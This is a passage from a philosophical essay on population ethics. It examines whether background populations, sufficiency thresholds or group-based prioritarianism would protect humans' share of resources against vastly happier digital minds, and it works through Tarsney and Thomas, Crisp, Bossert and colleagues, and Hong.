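The examples also leave out everyone who would exist in either case. About 100 billion humans have already lived, and if whole lives count, no choice we make now can produce a world containing only happy digital minds. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that including such people can change what egalitarian theories imply. They use the term "background population" for the beings whose number at each level of well-being does not depend on our choice. If this population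 is large enough, various egalitarian theories rank our options as some form of prioritarianism would.

The result covers theories that start with total or average well-being and subtract a penalty for inequality. In the average version, the penalty must depend only on the proportions of the population at each level of well-being. In the total version, it must also grow in proportion to the population. Both penalties must change smoothly as the proportions at each level change. As the background grows with its proportions held fixed, such a theory comes to agree with one that gives each life a value of its own and adds up these values. The resulting theory gives at least weak priority to the worse-off if, under the original theory, an outcome never becomes worse when someone is made better off or when well-being is transferred without loss from a better-off to a worse-off person.

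The Gini score shows why. Its penalty is the sum of the gaps between all pairs, divided by the size of the population. In the original example, the gaps between humans and minds add up to 247.5 million, and dividing by 550 gives the penalty of 450,000. Now suppose that a million small animals, each with a lifetime well-being of 10, exist whatever we do. Dividing the same 247.5 million by about a million gives only 247. The inequality between humans and minds now barely affects the score, and the rest of the penalty comes from each individual's gap from the animals, which doesn't depend on who else we create. A human at 100 is 90 points above the animals, so she adds about 100 − 90 = 10 to the score. Together, the humans now raise it by about 500. Their existence starts to raise the score once there are roughly 11,000 animals, or about 20 for every human or mind.

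By the same arithmetic, a mind at 10,000 also contributes only about 10, because the Gini penalty cancels almost all of its well-being above the animals' level. Tarsney and Thomas therefore give the penalty less than this strength in their version of the theory. If we halve it, and everyone in a very large background is at the same level, each new life contributes its own well-being minus half its distance from that level:

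| Level of the background | One human at 100 | Ten minds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 45 | 49,950 |
| 10 | 55 | 50,050 |
| 10,000 | −4,850 | 100,000 |

If the background consists mostly of animals with short lives, the humans' existence is good, and an egalitarian no longer has a reason to prefer a world without them. If it consists mostly of beings as happy as super-beneficiaries, the humans' existence is still bad. Replacing a human with ten minds is an improvement in every row, even at full strength with a background at 10, because the human contributes about 10 and so does each of the ten minds.

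### Which defences does the background remove?

A large background population can also reverse rankings that favored humans in earlier examples. Average prioritarianism ranked one human at 100 above 11 minds at 1. But if 100 beings with a well-being of zero also exist in both cases, the average square root is 10/101, or 0.0990, with the human and 11/111, or 0.0991, with the minds, so the outcome with the minds is slightly better. As more beings at zero are added, the theory's rankings become more like those of ordinary square-root prioritarianism.

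Tarsney and Thomas call the general problem Repugnant Addition. Even if a theory never prefers a world of barely happy people to a world of very happy ones, it may prefer to add the barely happy people, rather than the very happy ones, to an existing population. Average utilitarianism does this, for example, when there is a large background population with an average well-being of zero. They add that all natural egalitarian theories of the kind their result covers do it too. Francis thought becoming an egalitarian was a reasonable response to prioritarianism's preference for many less happy lives. The background population makes that response less attractive, because many egalitarians would have similar preferences in a large enough universe.

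Sakamoto's theory protected humans through the geometric mean of everyone's well-being, but if even one past animal had a life not worth living, that mean is zero whatever we do. The theory then ranks our options only by the sum of weighted well-being, as total prioritarianism does.

Rank-discounting with Asheim and Zuber's shrinking weights is an exception. Tarsney and Thomas show that it approaches absolute priority for the worse-off, rather than ordinary prioritarianism, with a critical level equal to the highest well-being in the background. If anyone in a large enough background is above 100, adding a human at 100 can make the world worse, and perhaps no number of much happier lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas write that this "seems crazy to us". If the weights instead level off above zero, the theory approaches total utilitarianism, as long as nobody we might add is worse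 off than the worst-off member of the background.

### How large is the background, and should it count?

Tarsney and Thomas give a deliberately low estimate of the background population. At least 100 billion wild mammals are alive today. If the number has been similar since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and one in ten has died each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since then. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive now, so the background population could easily be large enough for choices between billions of humans and billions of minds.

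The background population might not be large enough if digital minds spread through space. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of 100 subjective years each, which would make Earth's past animals negligible. To be large enough, the background would have to include many other civilisations. The universe is probably at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, most of them are beyond our influence. But nobody knows whether other civilisations exist or how well off their members are. The egalitarian verdict on future humans could therefore depend on whether distant aliens are happy, which is hard to believe.

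An egalitarian could shrink the background by counting simple animals for less. Kagan suggested that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a person, which would still leave the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting mice by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would leave about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. An egalitarian would have to exclude nearly all animals to make the background small.

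Another way is to count only those who will live in the part of the future we can affect. This fits the intuition that the well-being of ancient animals can't matter to what we do now. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can put people with the same values in conflict. In their example, two average utilitarians, A and B, each ignore the past when they choose. A must create either someone with well-being 0, who will be dead when B chooses, or someone at −1, who will still be alive. B will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the person at 0, B will ignore her and create the one person at 6. If A creates the person at −1, B will create the three at 5 to raise the average. A therefore creates the person at −1, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

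Even if we ignore the past, a background population might remain. At least 10¹² mammals will be born over the next century, and most of our choices will barely change how many wild animals live at each level of well-being during that time. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson regard leaving unaffected populations out of such comparisons as "normatively irrelevant". They prove that once we include these populations, every plausible ranking implies some instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

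These arguments are weaker against an egalitarian who cares only about inequality between beings who interact. She has a principled reason to ignore extinct animals and distant aliens, since nobody alive today can treat them unfairly. But she also loses the benefit of counting them as a background population. If humans and super-beneficiaries share a society, the gap between them counts in full, and the humans' existence lowers the Gini score as in the original example.

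Egalitarians who do count the background face a practical problem, because someone else could deliberately change it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in our galaxy and total utilitarians in Andromeda. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of simple creatures with well-being close to zero and send the average utilitarians proof. The average utilitarians would then have to act almost exactly like total utilitarians. Someone could do something similar within our own galaxy using digital minds, since running vast numbers of very simple ones might take little computing power. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a strong objection, because almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

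## Does a threshold of "enough" protect humans better?

Under most prioritarian and egalitarian theories, enough small gains to digital minds can outweigh a large loss to a human. Many sufficientarians rule this out by giving absolute priority to anyone below a threshold of "enough", so no number of benefits to minds above it can outweigh a benefit to a human below it. How well this protects humans depends on where the threshold lies and how many digital minds are also below it.

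### Three versions of the view

The modern debate began with Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, which argued that what matters is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. For Frankfurt, the best outcome is one where as many people as possible have enough. How far the others fall short does not count, so if the threshold is 80, raising someone from 1 to 79 does not improve the outcome.

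In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp reaches a different version by testing prioritarianism against large numbers. Ten people have a well-being of 1, and 15,000 people have 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each by 50 points, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, worth one point. Crisp gives the lowest step on the scale a weight of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1 at the top. Relieving the pain then scores 37,750, and the chocolates score 45,000. A steeper weighting only raises the number of chocolates needed to outweigh the pain relief.

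Crisp considers giving less weight to additional beneficiaries when they are well off, but rejects this because of his Beverly Hills case. In it, fine wine that would raise each recipient's well-being by two points can go either to ten people at 80 or to 10,000 people at 90. He finds it absurd to insist on giving it to the ten, and concludes that priority stops once people have enough. He places the threshold where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. Non-trivial benefits to people below it have absolute priority over benefits to anyone above it. These benefits matter more the larger they are, the more people receive them and the worse off those people are. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp thinks it plausible to add up well-being.

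The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Crisp's view into a formula with two scores. If T is the threshold and w an individual's well-being, then

first score = sum of g(the lower of w and T)

second score = sum of (the higher of w and T)

The first score caps everyone's well-being at the threshold and applies the prioritarian weighting function g. The second counts only differences above the threshold and gives them no extra weight. The outcome with the higher first score is better, and the second score only breaks ties.

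This formula covers outcomes that contain the same people. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) extends the idea to populations of different sizes. It compares shortfalls first, so a life below the threshold always counts against an outcome. If two outcomes have equal shortfalls, it ranks them by the sum of g(w) − g(c) over every life at or above the threshold, where c is a critical level. In critical-level sufficientarianism, c is the threshold.

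Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can be higher than the threshold but not lower. Suppose the threshold were 80 and the critical level 50. Adding someone at 60 would then be an improvement among those below the threshold, while adding the same person at 100 would make no difference there. Absolute priority for those below the threshold would therefore make it better to add the person at 60 than at 100, which is absurd.

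### Sharing resources with digital minds

Suppose the threshold is 150, and humans at 100 share the world with super-beneficiaries at 10,000. Raising one human by a point is then better than any benefit to any number of super-beneficiaries. For a prioritarian with γ = 2, by contrast, slightly more than 10,000 super-beneficiaries gaining a point each would outweigh her gain. Crisp accepts this kind of absolute priority for those below the threshold. With a threshold of 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than any number of people from 26 to 100.

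The protection is easier to judge when resources are limited. As in the earlier calculations, assume each unit of resources gives a human one point of well-being and a digital mind 1,000. If the threshold is 80, a human needs 80 units to have enough and a digital mind needs 0.08. Suppose the world has 1,600 units for every human. The table shows how many units each human receives under two prioritarian theories and under the two-score formula with the square root as g.

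| Digital minds per human | Square root, no threshold | γ = 2, no threshold | Square root, threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 49 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.00016 | 5 | 80 |
| 19,000 | 0.00008 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 20,000 | 0.00008 | 2.5 | 0.00008 |

Up to 19,000 digital minds per human, the threshold keeps humans' share constant as the minds multiply, which no prioritarian weighting could do. With 19,000 minds there is exactly enough for everyone, and with any more, someone has to fall short. Taking a unit from digital minds puts them 1,000 points further below the threshold, whereas taking it from a human puts her only one point further below. The humans therefore bear almost the whole loss, and by 20,000 minds they have almost nothing left. A steeper weighting below the threshold helps them only slightly. With γ = 2, each human would still drop from 80 units to 2.5.

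Counting how many individuals have enough leads to a similar collapse, but spreads the loss differently. With 19,500 digital minds per human, 40 units per human remain after every digital mind has enough. Under the two-score formula, each human gets 40. Under the head count, half of them get 80, which is enough, and the other half get nothing, because two people at 40 would both fall short. Bossert and colleagues criticise Frankfurt's view for permitting such unequal distributions when resources are scarce.

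Digital minds with short lives would also fall below the threshold. If one with a lifetime well-being of 1 could live a little longer, that benefit would take absolute priority over everything humans have above 80, unless it was trivial. Humans at 100 could lose a fifth of their well-being this way. Crisp's view allows some compassion for a human whose life is good overall but who is in agony now, because he thinks compassion depends both on whole lives and on how someone is faring at the time.

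Once everyone has enough, the theory goes back to adding up well-being, and super-beneficiaries receive everything that is left. With 1,000 minds per human, each mind ends up at 1,520 and each human at 80. If the world became ten times as rich, the humans would still be at 80. Bossert and colleagues point out that when there is enough for everyone, their theory gives the same results as utilitarianism with a guaranteed minimum. They cite experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which people preferred that rule both to plain utilitarianism and to maximizing the position of the worst-off. But the participants were choosing a rule for human societies, where nobody turns resources into well-being a thousand times as efficiently as anyone else.

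The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Brown with a variant that keeps the threshold but also gives priority to the worse-off above it. If γ = 2 above the threshold, each human in the richer world would receive about 490 units instead of 80. Humans would then benefit from growth, but adding digital minds would again reduce their share until it reached the minimum.

### Replacing a human with ten happier minds

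The creation case is a choice between one human at 100 and ten digital minds at 10,000. The next table ranks these outcomes and an empty world under three theories. The middle row is based only on shortfalls, and the last row uses the square root and a critical level equal to the threshold.

| | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | Minds, human, nobody | Minds first, human and nobody tied |
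| Least shortfall | All three tied | Minds and nobody tied, human last |
| Critical-level sufficientarianism | Minds, human, nobody | Minds, nobody, human |

With a threshold of 80, the human and the minds all have enough. The head count ranks ten individuals with enough above one. It ranks ten minds at 80 just as highly, so it favours whichever kind of mind needs the fewest resources to reach the threshold. Stroppa notes that counting heads blocks the Monstrous Conclusion, since any two people who have enough are better than one giant mind. But the same rule favours super-beneficiaries who outnumber the humans they replace. On the critical-level theory there is no shortfall to compare, so the result depends on the lives above the threshold, where the human contributes 1.1 and the ten minds contribute 911.

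If the threshold is 150, only the human falls below it. Replacing her removes that shortfall, which has absolute priority, so replacing her with even a single mind at 150 would be better. The threshold that gave humans their strongest claim on resources therefore counts against creating them, unless there are enough resources to bring them up to it.

The empty world ranks highly for the same reason. The theory that Bossert and colleagues propose covers only populations of at least one, but zero is a natural score for an empty world. Even without this extension, the theory ranks a world with one mind at 150 above a world with a trillion minds at 10,000 and one human at 149. Past lives make no difference, because the theory satisfies separability. But if one future human in a billion would have less than enough, the theory implies that it would be better if no more humans were born, however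 good the other lives would be. As with the Asymmetry, this favours digital minds if engineers can reliably design them to have good enough lives.

Zameska, commenting on the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's book about health-care priorities, defends a theory with a similar implication. Its first priority is to minimise the number of lives below the threshold, and its second is to minimise the depth of their shortfalls. Well-being above the threshold matters only after that. Zameska favours minimising because if we only count the people who have enough, adding people who don't makes the outcome no worse. With a threshold of 10, that count ranks two people at −5 and one at 10 equal to four people at −5 and one at 10. This is a real defect, but a theory that counts every life below the threshold as a loss has to rank an empty world above any world where someone falls below it.

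A sufficientarian could instead treat lives below the threshold as good by summing the first score of the two-score formula across populations of different sizes. With a threshold of 80, a human at 100 then contributes the square root of 80, or about 8.94. Nine digital minds at 1 contribute 9, so they are better than the human. They are also better than one super-beneficiary at any level, because nothing above 80 affects the first score. This brings back the prioritarian's preference for many barely happy minds, except that no amount of happiness above the threshold can now outweigh their number.

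The critical-level theory avoids this preference. With a threshold of 80, no number of minds at 79 is better than one human at 100. Bossert and colleagues prove that any threshold above zero blocks the Repugnant Conclusion but leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If we ignore the weighting function, 200 lives at 79 have a combined shortfall of 200 and one life at −100 has a shortfall of 180, so adding the miserable life is better. To avoid both conclusions, the threshold must be zero and the critical level must be above zero, but a threshold of zero gives no priority to any human whose life is worth living.

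### Is the same amount enough for every kind of mind?

Crisp tests a single threshold with a thousand humans at a welfare level of 6, a contented dog at 3, and a threshold of 5. We can relieve the humans' pain, which raises each of them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits for life, which raises it to 4. If those below the threshold have absolute priority, we should give the dog the biscuits. Crisp is willing to take this result seriously, and says he can feel something like compassion for a contented animal. Simple digital minds would be in the dog's position if their design kept them below the threshold. A society could then be obliged to give everything humans have above the threshold to millions of programs that can never reach it.

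Crisp's alternative is to judge how well a being is doing by a standard suited to it, as in the earlier proposals that measured well-being against capacity. Here too, a standard that rises with capacity can work against humans. If 80 is enough for a human and 8,000 for a super-beneficiary, a super-beneficiary at 5,000 takes absolute priority over a human at 90.

According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), Frankfurt's own standard of enough is reasonable contentment, which may also vary between people because their aims and circumstances differ. A digital mind's designer chooses its aims. A mind that wants only one press of a red button would have enough almost immediately, while one with endless ambitions might never have enough. Requiring contentment to be reasonable should rule out some of the endless ambitions, but we would then have to say which aims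 are reasonable for a mind very unlike ours.

Crisp imagines a universe with trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth, much like super-beneficiaries, and asks whether the spectator would then set the threshold much higher. He tentatively answers that eighty years of high-quality human life is "enough, and plausibly more than enough, for any being". This fits his idea that compassion responds to a lack, since a good human life does not lack anything merely because happier lives exist elsewhere. But it also means that humans with good lives have no priority over super-beneficiaries. If the threshold were above the super-beneficiaries' level, everyone would be below it and the theory would treat them as prioritarians do. Humans have absolute priority over super-beneficiaries only if the threshold is above the humans' level and no higher than the super-beneficiaries'.

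### The sharp break

Stroppa objects that sufficientarians treat a level of well-being just below the threshold completely differently from one just above it, however close the two are. With a threshold of 80, they hold that raising someone from 79.8 to 79.9 is better than raising someone else from 80.1 to 10,000. Crisp avoids this example by excluding trivial benefits, but a similar one arises with the smallest benefit that isn't trivial. Stroppa sees no plausible point on the scale for such a break, and cites Paula Casal and Richard Arneson among the critics who agree. The break also affects replacement, because on the critical-level theory about 190 minds at 80.1 are better than one human at 100, but no number of minds at 79.9 would be.

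Crisp appeals to compassion as a principled reason for a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that compassion may be a poor guide to distribution, or may never run out. In an example from Holtug, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100, and 100 good years are enough. A drug could be shared so that everyone lives for 200 years instead. On Crisp's view, the two outcomes are equally good, because everyone has enough and the total is the same, but the equal outcome seems better. The example is a good test for digital minds, which might live far longer than humans.

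Arneson also objects to theories that give special importance to crossing the threshold. Suppose that we can either raise millions of people from hellish lives to a level close to the threshold, or move one person from just below the threshold onto it. Counting the people who reach the threshold favours helping the one person, and so does Zameska's theory. Zameska answers with a case from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, in which we can either cure one young person of a fatal disease or give 100,000 people with that disease one very pleasant day before they die. The pleasant days add up to more well-being, so prioritarians may have to choose them, whereas absolute priority for crossing the threshold favours the cure. The two objections are about equally strong. But companies could easily create vast numbers of digital minds with one pleasant day each, and Zameska's rule stops those days from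 together outweighing a full life.

Sufficientarians don't have to give crossing the threshold special importance. In the theory of Bossert and colleagues, each life below the threshold can carry a fixed penalty in addition to its shortfall. The larger the penalty, the closer the theory comes to a head count of lives below the threshold. They show that the penalty must be zero if a transfer to a worse-off person is always an improvement, even when the giver drops just below the threshold. Without the penalty, Arneson's example no longer counts against the theory, because raising millions of people out of hell removes far more shortfall. The theory still treats benefits below and above the threshold differently.

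*Sufficiency or Priority?* sets out a weaker view that removes this break. The extra weight for the worse-off shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold, and the size and number of benefits count throughout. This view is more believable, but it gives up absolute priority. If a one-point gain counts four times as much for a human at 100 as for a super-beneficiary, one-point gains for five super-beneficiaries outweigh hers. Liam Shields similarly requires only that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. That change need not give absolute priority to those below the threshold, and unless it does, a large enough number of digital minds can still outweigh humans.

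### More than one threshold

Bossert and colleagues report that Casal and Robert Huseby have explored views with several thresholds, the lowest for the basic needs of a decent life and higher ones for a flourishing life. Suppose the thresholds are 50 and 150. Digital minds at 40 then come before humans at 100, who come before super-beneficiaries at 10,000. This gives humans a claim to more than bare sufficiency without ranking them alongside the destitute. However, if people below each threshold have absolute priority over those above it, defenders of the view must justify two sharp breaks instead of one, and a human at 100 once again counts as falling short in the creation case.

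A threshold could also move. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* combines a fixed threshold like Crisp's with a second one that depends on relative fairness. If the second threshold rises when super-beneficiaries arrive, humans at 100 gain a claim to some of the surplus. But their lives would fall short only because others were happier, and a theory that minimises shortfalls would give a reason to prefer a world without those humans, much as the egalitarian theories did.

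An upper limit might help humans more when resources are shared. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out that Casal's standard definition of sufficientarianism rejects egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the threshold but does not rule out limits on how much anyone should have. Suppose well-being above 1,000 adds no value. In the world with 1,600 units and 1,000 digital minds per human, the minds reach the limit with one unit each, and each human receives the remaining 600 units instead of 80. With 1,520 or more minds per human, there is no surplus, and each human again receives 80. In the creation case, the limit does not help humans, just as Hong's cap on the value of well-being did not.

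## Does giving priority to groups secure humans a share?

Most theories that favour the worse-off still let humanity's share of resources shrink as digital minds multiply, because each new mind adds its own claim. Hong tries to prevent this by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. His theory, Group Prioritarianism, adds up the well-being in each group, applies the weighting function g to each total, and adds the results. If humans are one group and super-beneficiaries are another, a trillion super-beneficiaries have no stronger claim than a thousand with the same total well-being.

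### Dividing resources between two groups

Suppose humans receive x per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries receive y per cent, so that x + y = 100. Each per cent produces one unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 units for super-beneficiaries. With the square root as g, the best division maximizes

√x + √(1,000y)

The best division is y = 1,000x, where moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference. Humans then get 100/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. With the logarithm, the quantity to maximize is ln x + ln y + ln 1,000. The efficiency of the super-beneficiaries only adds the constant ln 1,000, so it doesn't affect the division, and each group gets half. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans still get half with the logarithm but only 0.01 per cent with the square root.

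Hong reports only these results, but the formula is the one that divided resources between one human and one digital mind, with groups in place of individuals. It can therefore be extended to stronger priority:

| Strength of priority | Humanity's share, digital minds 1,000 times as efficient | Humanity's share, 10,000 times as efficient | Share under individual priority, 1,000 times as efficient and 1,000 minds per human |
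|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 0.1% | 0.01% | one millionth |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| γ = 2 | 97% | 99% | 3% |

The number of minds doesn't appear in the calculation for groups. If an owner divides the same hardware among ten times as many minds and total well-being stays the same, humanity's share doesn't change. Adding minds can change humanity's share only if the group then gets more total well-being from the same resources. If the same resources can support ten times as many equally happy minds, humanity's share falls to about a tenth under the square root but stays at half under the logarithm.

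Strong priority now has the opposite problem of giving super-beneficiaries too little. With γ = 2, they get 3 per cent of resources, although they would get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit as humans do. The world loses about 97 per cent of the well-being it could have had, compared with half under the logarithm.

### Does it stop replacement?

Hong mainly aims to reject Beneficent Replacement, the principle that replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries is always an improvement. If a world can support 100 humans at 100 each, the best population under the logarithm is 50 humans and 500 super-beneficiaries, so the fifty-first replacement makes the world worse.

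With the square root, keeping one human is better than replacing them all only if there are resources for more than about 250 humans. When there are resources for only 100, replacing the last human still raises the value of the outcome, from 3,156 to 3,162, because that one human uses 1 per cent of the resources. If there are resources for eight billion, the best population includes about eight million humans.

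Even in that larger world, the square root gives an outcome with no humans 99.95 per cent of the value of the best division. If removing humans made super-beneficiaries 0.1 per cent more efficient, the two outcomes would be equally good. The square root therefore supports Hong's claim that humanity should not be replaced, but a small practical advantage from replacement could reverse that result. The logarithm protects humans much more strongly, but it gives up half the total well-being.

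### Three cases for counting groups

Hong offers three cases to show that we already care about the well-being of groups:

- **Job Offer.** Two equally qualified and equally well-off people want a job. One belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a historically marginalized one. It may seem better to hire the second.
- **Save the Polar Bears.** A nature preserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being a year. A shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people one extra unit each, but the bears would die out. Saving the bears may seem better, although the mall produces twice as much well-being.
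- **Reparations.** Two groups are equally well off now, but one oppressed the other in the past. Moving some well-being to the formerly oppressed group may seem an improvement even if the total stays the same.

The theory strongly favors the bears' 500 units over another 1,000 units for humanity. When each group's total is valued by its square root, the bears' 500 units contribute about 22. If humanity's total is already a million, another 1,000 units add only about 0.5.

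Hong acknowledges that we could explain these judgements by valuing diversity, biodiversity or justice for their own sake. He prefers to explain all three judgements through well-being, so that people who value only well-being can also defend humanity. But Job Offer doesn't fit a theory about group totals very well. Suppose a privileged minority of one million people each have a well-being of 100, and an oppressed majority of ten million each have 20. The majority has twice the total well-being, so Group Prioritarianism favours hiring the candidate from the privileged minority. Our sympathy in cases like this seems to depend on injustice, or on how badly off the members are, and not on the group's total.

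### Which groups count?

The theory's verdicts depend on how we divide individuals into groups. If everyone is in a group of their own, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone is in the same group and we measure that group by its total, the theory ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does. Both views support replacing humans with super-beneficiaries.

Hong suggests that a feature defines a relevant group if it helps explain large differences in well-being. Race and gender can qualify, but a surname beginning with K does not. Being a super-beneficiary clearly qualifies. He adds that some groups matter even when their members are no worse off than others, such as the Cantonese-speaking minority in China. By analogy, humans outnumbered by AIs whose lives are about as good as theirs could still have a claim to human schools and to planets where humans can live.

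An obvious objection is that groups can be gerrymandered. Someone could define a group as everyone who is exactly as well off as Bob, and if no two people are equally well off, every group defined this way has one member. Hong replies that we can reject this group by asking whether it would be better to transfer well-being to it just because it is Bob's group, and the answer is obviously no. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis's theory depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and we decide that partly by asking which counterfactuals seem true.

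In an earlier draft, signed FSH, Hong doubted that anyone could find a good theory of groups, because any set of principles would probably admit some irrelevant group. In the published version, he says only that a full theory is beyond the paper's scope.

The comparison with Lewis shows that a theory can be useful before we have defined its central term. But if our judgements about redistribution decide which groups count, the theory can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that humans deserve a share. That person can reply that the division between humans and digital minds is no more relevant than a division by surname.

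### Many kinds of digital mind

Digital minds may not form a single group. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If some kinds are also much happier than others, they would belong to different groups under Hong's test. The next table shows humanity's share when every digital group is 1,000 times as efficient as humans.

| Number of digital groups | Square root | Logarithm | γ = 2 |
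|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 1% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

Humanity's share now shrinks as groups multiply, just as it shrank under ordinary prioritarianism as individuals multiplied. Humans could reply that they form many groups too. With 100 human groups and 100 digital ones, humans again get half under the logarithm. But companies could design new kinds of mind much faster than new human cultures develop.

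Hong considers an argument in which ten super-beneficiaries from a new group replace each human. He answers that we cannot really make every new super-beneficiary part of a new group, since we would have to treat each group completely differently socially. This is a fair reply to an argument that requires millions of separate groups, but it is less convincing against one that requires only a hundred, which is enough to reduce humanity's share under the logarithm to 1 per cent.

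### New groups and incomparable worlds

If creating groups could make the world better, dividing people would count as an improvement under Group Prioritarianism. Suppose each group contributes the square root of its total well-being. A society that forms a single group with a total of 1,000 then contributes 31.6. If it begins to oppress bald people slightly, they become a separate group with a total of 490, while everyone else has 500. Total well-being has fallen by 10, but the two groups together contribute 44.5.

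Hong finds it ridiculous that oppression could improve the world in this way. He therefore adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which two populations are incomparable if they contain different groups. The principle adapts Narveson's slogan about people to groups, so that we should make groups happy but have no reason to create happy groups.

Hong applies this principle to three possible futures: one with only humans, one in which humans and super-beneficiaries live together, and one in which super-beneficiaries replace humans. Humanity already exists, so the human group is part of all three. The future with only humans is incomparable with the other two because it lacks the group of super-beneficiaries. The other two are comparable because they contain the same groups, and the one in which humans survive is better.

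The theory therefore counts against letting super-beneficiaries replace humans but does not settle whether to create them. It still protects humans more than a strong person-affecting view does, because on that view the future without humans is not worse than the one in which humans survive alongside super-beneficiaries.

The principle has implications that are hard to accept, though. Hong concedes that creating a group through oppression would not make the world worse either. The principle also seems to imply that creating a new group of tormented digital minds would not make the world worse, since the populations with and without them contain different groups. In the earlier draft, FSH accepts a milder case, in which we can use up resources and leave behind a new insect species, or conserve them and leave behind a new bird species with better lives. He sees no reason to give up our own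 well-being for the birds. Many people would agree about birds and insects, but would disagree if the choice were between blissful minds and miserable ones.

Hong could instead treat effects on groups as one consideration among several. Oppression could then be bad because it lowers total well-being. But the gain in total well-being from replacing humans could also outweigh the harm to humanity as a group. Hong chooses the strong principle partly "in the interests of humanity", but the fact that a principle would benefit humans is not a reason to believe it.

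### The well-being of past humans

Parfit objected to averaging well-being because it could make the value of having children depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Group Prioritarianism has a similar implication. In Hong's example, we can give a chocolate bar to either Asim, an Egyptian, or Brandon, a non-Egyptian, who are equally well off. If ancient Egypt had a golden age that raised the Egyptians' total well-being above that of Brandon's group, then on this view we should give it to Brandon.

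Hong considers this less serious than Parfit's objection, because it doesn't imply that benefiting a group or prolonging its existence makes the world worse. He even sees it as an advantage that history matters, since a past injustice can still call for reparations after the victims' descendants have caught up.

But counting past well-being can reduce humanity's share. About 100 billion humans have already lived, while super-beneficiaries would start from zero. Suppose humans so far have had as much well-being as 25 billion good lives contain. Under the logarithm, humans should get no further resources unless the future could support more than 25 billion good human lives, or about 250 years' worth at today's population. Under the square root, with digital minds 1,000 times as efficient, the threshold rises to 25 trillion such lives, or 250,000 years' worth. If the future could support far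 more lives than these thresholds, humanity's share approaches the figures given earlier.

Hong could avoid this by counting only future well-being, but then he could no longer explain reparations, which was one of his three reasons for caring about groups.

### Neglecting the masses

Hong finds another case "much more worrying". The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. If the Masses are numerous enough, they have more total well-being than the Few, so they count as the better-off group. If g is also concave enough, the theory favours creating the new royal.

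The case requires a γ above 1, so neither of the functions in Hong's calculations is concave enough. Under the logarithm, doubling a group's total adds the same value however large the group is, so a new royal would have to double the Few's total to add as much value as doubling another group's. Under the square root, helping the Masses is even better.

A similar problem does arise for both functions when the benefits are smaller. Suppose ten royals are at 1,000 and a billion other people are at 1. One point for a royal then counts as much as 316 points for the others under the square root, and 100,000 points under the logarithm. Similarly, if a trillion digital minds were at 1 and eight billion humans were at 100, the minds would have the higher total, so humans would get priority despite having far better lives.

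One of Hong's replies is to measure groups differently. On a view that the philosopher Thomas Hurka has discussed, adding people to a small population increases its value almost as much as it would on total utilitarianism, but average well-being matters more as the population grows. In a crude version, a group's score is its average well-being multiplied by its size, with size capped at 1,000. The ten royals then score 10,000 and the Masses, who number a billion, score 1,000, so the Masses are the worse-off group.

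This solves the problem with the Masses but weakens the protection for humans. In the crude version, a human group of eight billion scores no higher than a group of a thousand who are equally happy, so the theory would give us a reason to preserve some humans but little reason to preserve many.

### From above and below

Hong's other reply is to accept that the Few should sometimes come first, because humans need this rule themselves. We are the Few compared with insects, so if the Masses always came first, all our resources might have to go to insects, or to a swarm of AIs with even less well-being than an insect. But we are the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, and we would lose everything to them if the happiest group always came first. Hong regards his theory as a reasonable middle ground between these extremes. He grants that it may have strange implications, but argues that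 sacrifices must be made for humans to survive.

Theories that add up well-being face both threats. Caviola and Saad report the argument that humans may already be super-beneficiaries relative to insects, because our conscious lives may be richer. By contrast, Shulman and Bostrom note that if well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, insects may already have a far greater total capacity for well-being than humans.

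But a rule that protects humans' share from super-beneficiaries also protects insects' share from humans. Under the logarithmic rule, every group gets an equal share, however inefficiently it turns resources into well-being. If 99 animal species count as groups, humanity gets 1 per cent of resources even before anyone builds a digital mind. To avoid this, Hong would have to put all animals in one group or give their well-being less weight, and super-beneficiaries could then propose treating humans the same way.

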